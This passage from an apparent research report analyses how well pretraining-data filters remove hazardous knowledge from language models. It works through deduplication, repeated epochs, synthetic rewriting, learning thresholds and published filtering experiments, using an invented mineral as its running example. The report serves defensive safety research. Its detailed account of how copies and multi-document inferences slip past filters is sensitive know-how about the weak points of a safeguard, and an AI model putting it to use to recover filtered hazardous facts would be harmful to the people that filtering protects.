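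Deduplicating a corpus in separate parts has a similar effect. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filtered first, then split the corpus into 100 parts and deduplicated each one separately because of limits on computation. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes deduplication within each source as the most common practice and notes that it leaves the overlap between sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) removes exact duplicates from the whole corpus but looks for near-duplicates in 32 separate shards. If near-duplicates fall into those 32 shards at random, small clusters survive almost intact. A cluster of five pages keeps 4.7 of them on average, while a cluster of 50 keeps about 25 and a cluster of 5,000 keeps 32.

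The problem grows with the size of the crawl. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much raw data, and that quality filters favour pages with more duplicates. General filtering therefore tends to keep a well-written page about tarnite that has many near-copies.

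Developers have little incentive to remove these duplicates as long as the models perform well. In one of Fang and colleagues' comparisons, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 55.0 on a set of 22 tasks when they trained it on ordinary DCLM and 53.3 when they deduplicated the whole corpus first. The deduplicated version scored slightly higher on those tasks, 49.5 to 49.0, only at ten passes through the data.

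Reflection deduplicates more thoroughly. After removing exact duplicates, it divides its web text by subject, removes near-duplicates within each subject, and only then filters for quality. Excluding the non-English portion, the near-duplicate step removed 52.6% of the tokens. The company also deduplicates across the entire mixture of sources and accepts some wrong matches to find more duplicates.

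### Repeated epochs

A model can train on the same surviving document several times. Developers increasingly train for more than one epoch (a full pass through the training data) because strict filtering leaves them with less text than they want.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated only a little training data, training their filtered models for slightly more than one epoch so that every model saw the same number of tokens. If the removed documents had average length, deleting 8.42% of all documents would require about 1.09 epochs, so a model would see each surviving hazardous document about 9% more often than without the filter.

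Fang and colleagues compared training for ten epochs on a strictly filtered dataset with training for one epoch on the dataset it came from, which was ten times as large. The repeated data gave better models, provided they increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. They also found that repeating individual documents according to their quality could work better than sampling the dataset evenly.

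The amount of repetition can vary by subject. Reflection reports that its model made 1.73 passes through the pretraining data on average, but 2.32 through code, 2.11 through science and technical text, and 1.51 through English web pages. Within the English pages, it repeated the highest-quality text about twice. A hazardous document that looks like good technical writing would therefore be repeated more often than a forum post.

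FineWeb2 keeps one document from each duplicate cluster, records the cluster's size, and later uses these sizes to decide which documents to repeat, a step it calls rehydration. A page that the filter missed and deduplication reduced from 60 copies to one could therefore regain some of its weight in training.

Training for more epochs doesn't change the share of facts with at least one surviving copy, but it increases how often the model sees them. In the example with ten clusters, deduplication reduced the chance of at least five surviving copies from 18.3% to almost nothing. With five or more epochs, the model sees a fact at least five times even if only one page survives, so the chance of that many exposures is again 18.3%. This doesn't settle whether five readings of one page teach as much as five differently worded pages, but a developer who calculates K with a learning threshold should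 still report both the number of epochs and the number of surviving copies.

### Rewritten text

Synthetic rewriting increases both the number of copies and the number of readings. Developers who run short of good text use a language model to turn existing documents into new ones. In a stage after pretraining, Reflection used several open models to convert licensed source text into problems with checkable answers, worked procedures and dense summaries of knowledge. If a filter missed a kiln thread that mentions tarnite, such a pipeline could turn the thread into a fact sheet, an exam question and a set of instructions.

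Ordinary deduplication will not merge these versions because rewriting changes the wording, but they stay close in meaning. When Kazdan and colleagues repeated their nearest-neighbour measurement on 44 million synthetic documents, the neighbours became unexpectedly close in samples about a tenth the size needed with web text.

Suppose ten differently worded documents state tarnite's melting point, and a developer has each one rewritten four ways, keeping the fact each time. The filter misses 2% of all documents. When it misses a source document, however, it also misses half of that document's rewrites, because whatever caused the first miss will sometimes cause another. Apart from this dependence on the source, the filter's verdicts on rewrites of the same document are independent.

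| When the developer filters | Chance that the fact survives | Expected surviving copies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before rewriting only | 18.3% | 1.0 |
| After rewriting only | 45.8% | 1.0 |
| Before and after | 18.3% | 0.6 |
| Before and after, deleting a source and all its rewrites if any is flagged | 1.2% | 0.06 |

Filtering only at the start leaves every text derived from a missed document in the corpus. Filtering only at the end is worse for K, because each source then has five chances to pass the filter. Filtering at both points removes half the rewrites of the missed documents, but the fact remains in the originals.

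The large improvement comes from treating a flagged rewrite as evidence against its source. Rewriting may expose a fact that the original document hid. For example, a fact sheet about tarnite leaves out the text about kilns that lowered the original thread's hazard score. If the filter flags the fact sheet, the developer can delete the thread and its other rewrites too. This requires a record of which document produced which. Reflection already keeps such a record for its pretraining data, linking every span of tokens to its source document, though the company introduced it to make training runs easier to check and reproduce.

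Deleting whole families, like deleting whole clusters, increases the loss of harmless text. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent verdicts, it would remove 4.9% of harmless families, each made up of a source and four rewrites. A developer could reduce that loss by having a person or a stronger model read the source before deleting anything, since a family is much quicker to check than a cluster of thousands of pages.

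## How many surviving copies teach a model a fact

A copy that gets past the filter matters only if the model learns the fact from it. Earlier calculations represented this with a learning threshold, τ, but the values they used were only illustrations. Experiments on harmless facts don't give a single value to replace them. A very large model can sometimes answer questions about facts that appear only a few times in its training data, while a small model can fail to learn a fact that appears thousands of times. Learning also depends on how the copies are worded, how far apart they come in training, and what else is in the training data.

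### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts with the answers of several open models. Each model saw four sample questions with answers before a new question, and only an exact match counted as correct. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten training documents named both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

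About a third of such documents stated the fact in their sample, so ten documents correspond to roughly three copies. The 25% makes it unlikely that a model of this size needs hundreds of copies for every fact. It doesn't prove that three copies are enough, because the counts missed some copies and the model may have guessed some answers.

Between these two points, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If deleting documents had the reverse effect, a filter that caught 98% of 10,000 documents would leave 200 and lower accuracy only from 55% to about 38%. Catching 99.9% would leave ten documents and an accuracy of 25%. These estimates are rough because they assume a straight line between two points and rely on comparing different facts, not the same fact before and after filtering.

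Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. To check, Kandpal and colleagues took questions that five people had answered and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not harder in themselves. However, the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and it was often shorter for rare subjects.

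Accuracy also depended heavily on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version, so the smaller model must have missed more than three quarters of them. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring about rare facts, but a much smaller model can still learn a few dangerous ones without matching human accuracy on the whole set of questions.

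### Deleting documents and training again

To test whether the documents caused the correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another without the documents that matched their chosen questions. The second model did much worse on questions with many matching documents in C4. It did only slightly worse on questions with few, because the first model had answered few of these correctly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but this is unlikely to explain the large drop in accuracy on questions with many matching documents.

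A filter rarely removes every matching document, and this experiment doesn't show what a model learns from the last 2% of them. Nadkarni and colleagues made smaller changes to the training data. They started from checkpoints of the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, replaced some documents in the next stretch of training data, and retrained each model on that stretch alone. They then compared the result with the same model trained on the unaltered stretch.

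Their first test used simple facts, such as Picasa being a Google product, and the model had to pick the answer from a list. They chose facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of the stretch and kept answering correctly afterwards. Replacing every document that named both the subject and the answer (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents) lowered accuracy on these facts, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always choosing the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that baseline only when they replaced every document that named either one, which made up 17% to 44% of the data.

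For exam questions, which often don't contain two names to search for, they used BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, and replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question.

| Questions | Parameters | Original documents | Matching documents replaced | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
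| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

When Nadkarni and colleagues instead added documents, by moving high-scoring ones forward from the next stretch, the larger model's accuracy on SciQ questions it had not yet learned rose from 11.9% to 59.4%. Choosing documents by comparing embeddings had a smaller effect than choosing them with BM25 in every case, whether they were adding or removing documents.

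They concluded that the usual ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain which questions a model can answer. One reason is that the searches were imprecise. GPT-5 read 20 matches per question and classified between 10% and 61% as containing enough information to answer, depending on the questions and the search method. The searches probably also missed some copies, and the model had already trained on earlier, unaltered documents.

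Chance also affects whether a model learns a fact. The original model had answered all the selected questions correctly, but models retrained on the same documents answered only 78% to 90% of them correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences between identical runs to small variations that arise when many processors share the work. When just enough copies of a fact survive, a model might learn it in one training run but not in another.

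### Repeated and reworded copies

A model doesn't necessarily learn as much from reading one page five times as from reading five pages by different people. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) with short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on all the biographies, finetuned them on questions about half the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half.

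With only one biography per person, the models could recite the text but seldom answer a question about it, and neither larger models nor longer training helped. A companion paper with the same main title, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports 9.7% accuracy with one biography per person and more than 96.6% with five that differed in wording and sentence order. The models linked the details to the person's name when the wording varied, but otherwise spread them over all the words of the biography, which made them hard to retrieve with a question.

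If 50 mirrors of one page about tarnite survive a filter, a model trained on them may be able to complete a sentence from the page but not give tarnite's melting point. Five descriptions of tarnite by different people could teach it more, and a filter is also more likely to miss one of them.

A model trained on ordinary web text probably has less trouble with a fact that appears in only one wording than these experiments suggest, because web text contains plenty of other facts worded several ways and plenty of questions with answers. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some of the invented people several biographies, the models also got better at answering questions about people who had only one. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining had a similar effect. With one biography per person, the models then answered 86.6% of questions about people for whom they had seen no questions.

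Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested a model already trained on a great deal of such text. They resumed training versions of OLMo with one billion and seven billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its weights. They then measured the probability the model gave the right phrase in a sentence from the passage, in a paraphrase of that sentence, and in a sentence that combined several parts of the passage.

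Even one appearance raised all three probabilities, which then declined as training continued. Identical repetitions raised them more than rewordings did, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had about the same effect. Rewording mattered much less than Allen-Zhu and Li found, perhaps because OLMo had already learned from varied text how to store a fact. The measurements also differ, since a higher probability for the right phrase doesn't mean the model would produce it in an answer.

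Rewording did not consistently slow forgetting either. For sentences that combined several parts of a passage, the rate of forgetting after 500 billion tokens of training was 0.20 for repetitions and 0.15 for rewordings. After 1.5 trillion tokens, it was 0.16 for repetitions and 0.19 for rewordings.

### The time between copies

Chang and colleagues found that the model lost about the same share of what it had gained each time the number of steps since the last copy doubled. If the next copy arrives before the gain is gone, the gains add up. If copies are too far apart, the model may never learn the fact, however long it trains. They call the longest interval at which the model can still learn the fact the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the forgetting curves rather than by observing facts on either side of it.

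This would make τ depend on the spacing of copies as well as their number. In a training run of 500,000 steps, a fact with 500 evenly spread copies appears every 1,000 steps. A filter with 98% recall leaves ten copies on average, about 50,000 steps apart. Chang and colleagues also used ten copies, but 100 steps apart, so the ten that a filter misses could teach a model much less than theirs did. Larger batches help a model remember. When they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, they expected a gain to vanish after dozens of times less further training.

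### Abrupt thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on synthetic biographies mixed with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but its accuracy reached 80% when they made up 40%. At 20%, longer training didn't help. Accuracy was near zero even though the 410-million-parameter model saw each biography about 200 times and a 70-million-parameter model saw each one about 3,000 times.

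Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Storing a biography helps the model predict text only when that biography comes up, and the same capacity could improve its predictions of everything else. Below a certain frequency, the other uses help more, so the model doesn't learn the biography. Accuracy can fall sharply around that frequency. In one experiment, they kept the biographies' total share of the text fixed and varied the number of people. Accuracy fell from about 40% to near zero when the proportion of people included rose from 56.25% to 62.5%, which made each biography only about 10% less frequent.

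Their theory predicts how the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact, f, falls with model size, M:

f is proportional to 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly larger models get better at predicting web text. In their tests the exponent was 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28, so a model ten times as large could learn a fact that appeared about 14 times less often. But developers usually train larger models on more text. In ten times as much text, a fact that appears 14 times less often has only about 30% fewer copies.

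The share of hazardous facts that a model learns will probably rise gradually with the number of copies, rather than jump from none to nearly all as it did with the biographies. The biographies were equally frequent, equally difficult and a large part of the training text, so the models learned most of them or almost none. Hazardous facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so each may have its own threshold, which would produce a gradual rise like the one Kandpal and colleagues found. Procedures may have thresholds too, because Gu and colleagues saw the same abrupt change when they trained models on worked examples of calculating the slope of a line.

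Filtering can even help a model learn the facts that remain. When Gu and colleagues deleted half of a set of Wikipedia biographies but kept the set's share of the training text the same, the model learned four times as many facts. A developer would do something similar by filtering out half of a chemistry collection and repeating the rest to keep the proportion of chemistry constant. Rewriting documents as dense summaries could have the same effect. Adding biographies condensed to a name, a birth date and an occupation roughly doubled how often the model saw each fact, and the model again learned four times as many facts.

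### Why no single τ holds

The kind of text around a fact matters as well. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit after seeing each fact 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, the amount stored after 100 exposures fell to a twentieth. When a special token marked the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, the amount fell only by half.

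A copy on a site full of reliable facts may therefore teach a model more than one in a rambling forum thread. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a paper on how models draw inferences from their training data, cites related findings that models learned more from a source when other training data agreed with it than when other data contradicted it.

| Experiment | Parameters | Copies or exposures per fact | Result |
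|---|---:|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | 176 billion | About 3 (10 matching documents) | About 25% of answers correct |
| Kandpal and colleagues | 176 billion | About 3,300 (10,000 matching documents) | More than 55% correct |
| Chang and colleagues | 7 billion | 10, spaced 100 steps apart | Right phrase more probable, then fading |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | About 200 | Accuracy near zero |
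| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | About 3,000 | Accuracy near zero |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Several sizes | 100 | About 1 bit stored per parameter |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Several sizes | 1,000 | About 2 bits stored per parameter |

These results are hard to compare. The models differ in size by a factor of about 2,500, and the tests range from requiring exact answers to detecting small changes in probability. Some of the counts are exposures, which include repeated passes over the same text. The two smallest models also had hundreds of thousands of biographies to learn, while a developer's list of hazardous facts would take up little of a large model's capacity.

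The choice of τ can determine whether a filter appears effective. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 facts, with 98% recall and independent misses, 161 facts survive at τ = 1, 49 at τ = 5, 27 at τ = 10, and almost none at τ = 20. If misses on the same fact have a correlation of 0.2, about six facts still have 20 or more surviving copies. The cautious choice for a large model is τ = 1, since none of these experiments rules out learning from one copy.

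### Facts that no surviving document states

A model may also work out a fact that no document in its training data states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) studies whether a model could recover censored knowledge from scattered hints. In one experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places identified only by numbers, such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no document gave its name, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. The model still answered questions about the city's name, country and food correctly more often than expected by chance.

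The model had 5,045 examples for each unknown place and trained on nothing else during finetuning. Hints about a hazardous fact would probably be fewer, less regular and scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The method was also unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex patterns. The model did worse when, instead of finetuning it, the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt and did not let it reason in writing. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, and both models are now old.

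Some facts can be inferred by combining just two pages. One page might say that tarnite melts 40 °C below velnite, another invented mineral, and a second might give velnite's melting point as 352 °C. Neither page states that tarnite melts at 312 °C, so neither counts as a copy, and the filter has no reason to delete the page about velnite. Both pages could remain in the training data even if K were 100%.

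Answering the question then takes two-hop reasoning, in which the model recalls one fact and uses it to find another. Some evidence suggests that models are weak at this. In tests by Chang and colleagues, new passages raised the probability of sentences least when those sentences combined several parts of a passage, although these gains also tended to last longest. Each passage kept its parts together, whereas the two pages about tarnite and velnite could be millions of documents apart.

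This weakness may not offer protection if the model can write out its reasoning before it answers, because it could recall each temperature separately and then subtract. A developer should therefore test the trained model with questions that allow written reasoning as well as ones that require an immediate answer.

Chains like this might also explain some of what Nadkarni and colleagues found. When they removed the documents that named both the subject and the answer, accuracy stayed well above the baseline, and they suggest links across several documents as one possible cause. Accuracy fell to the baseline when they removed every document that named either one. That would break such a chain at both ends, but it would also remove many ordinary copies that the narrower search had missed, so the result doesn't show whether chains or missed copies had kept accuracy above the baseline.

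### A procedure in ten steps

The eight steps of the earlier procedure almost never all survived, but each had only ten copies. The chance that every step survives rises quickly with more copies per step. Suppose a procedure for firing tarnite has ten steps, every copy of a step is in a separate document, and a filter with 98% recall misses documents independently. If each step survives with probability p, all ten survive with probability p^10.

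| Copies of each step | Chance that a given step survives | Chance that all ten survive | Chance that at least nine survive |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 18.3% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 24% | 61% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 84% | 98.7% |

With 50 copies of each step, the filter typically leaves six or seven of the ten steps in the data, but it leaves the whole procedure only about once in 90 cases. With 100 copies, the chance that all ten steps survive rises to about 24%. The last column applies if a user, or the model itself, can work out one missing step from the other nine. At 100 copies per step, this raises the risk from 24% to 61%.

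The steps of a real procedure share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so the filter's misses are likely to be correlated across steps too. In the extreme case, where the steps always survive or disappear together, the 1.1% for 50 copies per step becomes 63.6%.

A document that contains the whole procedure is a more direct problem, because if it survives, all ten steps are still in the data no matter how many copies of the separate steps the filter removed. If a single manual contains one of the 50 copies of each step, it has a 2% chance of surviving, and the chance that all ten steps remain rises from 1.1% to about 3%. With five such manuals, that chance rises to about 10%.

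A single manual gives the model only one copy of each step. If the model needs several copies to learn a step, one pass over the manual may not be enough, but repeated epochs or rewritten versions of the manual could supply the rest. The manual does give the steps in order, whereas a model that learned them from ten unrelated documents would have to infer the order.

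## What models trained on filtered data still know

If a model can learn from the copies a filter misses, then a model trained on filtered data should retain some of what its developer tried to remove, and by some tests it does. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data with a blocklist that had about 98% recall on labelled documents. Their model kept more than half of its above-chance score on a multiple-choice test, but none of it on a similar test that didn't list the options. Surviving copies could explain the first result, but so could several other things, and the second result is evidence against that explanation.

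### Two tests of the same model

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the others, they applied either the strict filter (the blocklist alone) or the mild one (the blocklist followed by a classifier) at each stage.

The multiple-choice test is the harder set of 868 biology questions from WMDP. The other is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the prompt leaves out the answer options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer.

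| Filter on web text | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Margin above 25% that is left | Cloze |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 100% | 36.3% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 58% | 24.4% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 50% | 26.8% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 57% | 25.7% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 65% | 25.2% |

With the strict filter at both stages, the cloze score fell to chance. A test of 1,076 questions has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the true score could be as high as 27%. Even at 27%, the filtered model would have less than a fifth of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

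The two scores imply very different numbers of copies. Suppose that each question depends on one fact, that the filter misses 2% of copies independently, and that a model learns a fact from a single copy. For 58% of the facts to survive, each would need about 43 copies before filtering. The cloze result implies at most about ten. Both scores come from the same model and training documents, so the same number of copies can't explain both unless recognising an answer in a list takes less learning than ranking it first without the list.

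A model may still learn a repeated fact from the copies a filter misses, since Chang and colleagues found that one appearance of a passage made its facts slightly more probable to the model. But the cloze result is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that a filter with 98% recall leaves a model knowing most of the repeated facts.

The multiple-choice scores also don't follow the strictness of the filter. The mild filter deletes only documents that the strict one would also delete, so it should leave at least as many copies of each hazardous fact. Yet the model trained with the mild filter in the final stage scored 34.0%, while the model trained with the strict filter throughout scored 35.4%. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. On the cloze test, the model with the mild filter scored higher, as expected.

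O'Brien and colleagues checked whether filtering had merely left the model with too little practice at multiple-choice questions. They gave an unfiltered and a filtered model further training on 98,764 practice documents, after running the blocklist over them. Both models' scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them stayed roughly the same.

The missing knowledge also does not seem to be hidden in the model where a small change could recover it. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles how a model processes harmful text, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models could still use the knowledge when it was supplied, and they answered well when the researchers put an abstract containing the answer in the prompt.

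### Anthropic's filter and its synthetic test

The best classifier that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested, a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful, had an F1 of 0.96 on their test documents. The much smaller one that they ran over the whole corpus had an F1 of 0.94. Yet filtering with the smaller classifier reduced accuracy on WMDP only from 33.7% to 30.8%, which left two thirds of the margin above chance. The researchers chose a threshold at which they saw no significant loss in harmless abilities.

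A filter with an F1 of 0.94 could have a recall anywhere from 89%, if its precision is perfect, to 100%, if its precision is 89%. If its misses are independent, a filter with 89% recall would remove all ten copies of a fact only about 30% of the time. A filter with a high F1 can therefore have only a modest effect on the model, even if the test documents resemble the real corpus.

But they probably don't resemble it very closely. The harmful test documents were a language model's answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were its answers to ordinary science questions, so every harmful document was directly about the hazardous subject. The set contained nothing like half a sentence about tarnite in a kiln thread, or a table with the fact in one cell.

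Chen and colleagues suspected such a mismatch when they tried a two-step filter that added the top-scoring classifier. The resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered one. If the filter removed only documents that both classifiers flagged, it would have caught fewer than the first classifier alone, but this can't explain a score above the unfiltered model's. Chance may have contributed. The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that written instructions may define harm less well than labelled examples.

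They also tried deleting documents flagged by either the smaller classifier or a list of hazardous names. This didn't consistently improve the balance between safety and usefulness, which they took as a sign that the classifier already caught most documents with those names. If so, the surviving copies mainly use other names or mention the listed ones only briefly.

Copies would also survive if the filter's test documents were a poor match for the corpus. Suppose again that one surviving copy is enough to teach a fact. Two thirds of the facts would survive if each had about 18 copies and the filter caught 94% of copies. The same share would survive if each had one copy and the filter caught only 33% of the hazardous documents in the corpus. The WMDP score does not show which case applies, but the developer would need far higher recall on repeated facts in the first case and a classifier that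 works on ordinary web text in the second.

### Filtering medical text by document and by token

Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with token filtering on the same corpus. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test for dangerous abilities.

To label individual tokens, the researchers first ran text through a larger model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find about 600 features that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a medical token. The second rule let the labels cover a phrase such as "insert the catheter" as well as its keyword. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict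 these labels.

The classifier was used to mask medical tokens or to remove them. Masking lets the model read a token but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal doesn't train the model to predict the token either, and it replaces the token with a marker so the model never sees it.

Their main measure is compute slowdown. It starts from a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, here articles from the medical database PubMed:

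slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold, meaning the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold.

Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown reduces a model with 1.8 billion parameters to the level of one with about 330 million, well within the range they trained. A 7,000-fold slowdown reduces it to the level of one with about 22 million, smaller than any model they trained. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extrapolation, and its exact size is less certain than the fact that token removal has a large advantage.

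A slowdown also doesn't measure how many facts a model has lost, because loss on medical text depends on vocabulary and style too, and token filtering directly stops the model from learning to produce medical words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the measure favours masking for this reason, so they also asked the models questions. With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering did more damage than document filtering on another exam measure and in written answers to common health questions. It reduced the correctness of the written answers by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures).

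The near-chance exam scores are further evidence against the strong claim. Medical facts are common on the web, so a document filter with an F1 of 0.94 must have missed many copies of them. But small models can need hundreds or thousands of copies to learn a fact, so a larger model might have learned more from the copies the filter missed.

The document classifier made the weaker filter, even though its F1 was higher (0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier). The scores measure different things. A token filter can delete the half-sentence about tarnite and keep the rest of the kiln thread, while even a perfect document classifier has to keep or delete the whole thread.

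Models can learn from small fragments of text in their training documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a little French.

Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at different levels of strictness by training models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less.

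*DETER* shows that advantage less clearly. In its comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering removed fewer tokens than document filtering (15% compared with 20%) but raised the loss on correct medical answers more (by 2.61 compared with 1.37). This is the expected result if many medical passages are in documents that the document filter keeps. But token filtering also raised the loss on biology answers more, by 0.72 compared with 0.40, so the ratio of the medical increase to the biology increase was nearly the same for both methods.

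### What wrong labels do

In their label-flipping experiment, Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters. For a classifier with accuracy a and a share r of flipped labels, the total error rate is:

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The best classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so its error rate was 11% before any labels were flipped. Flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%. Small increases mattered most when the error rate was low.

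Random flips poorly imitate a filter that misses whole documents, because they rarely spare every token in a sentence such as "tarnite melts at 312 °C". With removal, a stray "312" among markers would teach the model very little, but with masking the model still receives "tarnite melts at" as context, so one wrong label on the number is enough to train it on the answer. If 50 documents contain the sentence and the number is a single token, masking with 5% of labels flipped would have a 92% chance of training the model on the answer at least once.

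A developer with a poor classifier can still lower its threshold to remove more text. Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering gave a better balance between medical and other knowledge if the model was large enough, because the model could learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. The filtering also made the models worse at everything for a given amount of compute. Repeated facts require very high recall, and a developer who filters aggressively enough to reach it should expect roughly the same loss.

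### Related proteins as surviving copies

A model might also learn what a deleted document said from similar documents that aren't copies of it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting hidden amino acids. Proteins with a common ancestor often have similar sequences, a little like two rewordings of the same text.

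The researchers removed increasingly broad groups of sequences from a database of about 49.5 million, then trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining sequences.

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the database |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
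| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

A non-viral protein counted as a close relative if it matched a viral one over most of its length, with at least 30% of the amino acids identical. The filters used database labels rather than a classifier's predictions, so they should have missed few of the unwanted sequences.

Relatives left in the training data did not make up for removed virus families the way surviving copies of a fact would. In the model with 650 million parameters, removing only the human-infecting families raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, even though their relatives remained. The broadest filter, which also covered other viruses and non-viral relatives, removed 42 times as many sequences and raised the loss by 0.161. The non-viral relatives can account for at most the difference of 0.059, a little over a third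 of the total increase, and some of that must come from the other viruses. The narrower filters also raised the loss mainly on the families they had removed. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the models needed data from a family to predict its sequences well and did not readily learn to do so from other families.

The models kept more of another ability, predicting how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196. Without any viral proteins in the training data, it still rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). Further training the most heavily filtered large model on measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered one. General knowledge of proteins can therefore improve a model's score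 on viral proteins even when the filter has removed all viral sequences and their close relatives.

The comparison with text is loose because a protein family is much broader than a fact. The database also had only one representative from each cluster of similar sequences, so deduplication had already removed the closest copies. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, and their averages combine very different results. In the largest model trained without viruses, a single virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the damage to sequence prediction.

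### Guesses, general knowledge and size

Some of the filtered models' multiple-choice score is probably guesswork. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions whose answers three larger models all guessed without seeing the question, but many of the remaining 868 may still be partly guessable. The three larger models guessed 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the full set correctly. Excluding those 405 questions, they scored about 34%, 29% and 27% on the other 868.

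The right floor for the harder set may therefore be above 25%. With a floor of 30%, the strictly filtered model would have kept about 41% of its margin instead of 58%. With a floor of 33.5%, the best guesser's score, it would have kept only a fifth. That floor is probably too high for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, since the three guessers were much larger and may have used their knowledge of biology to reject options.

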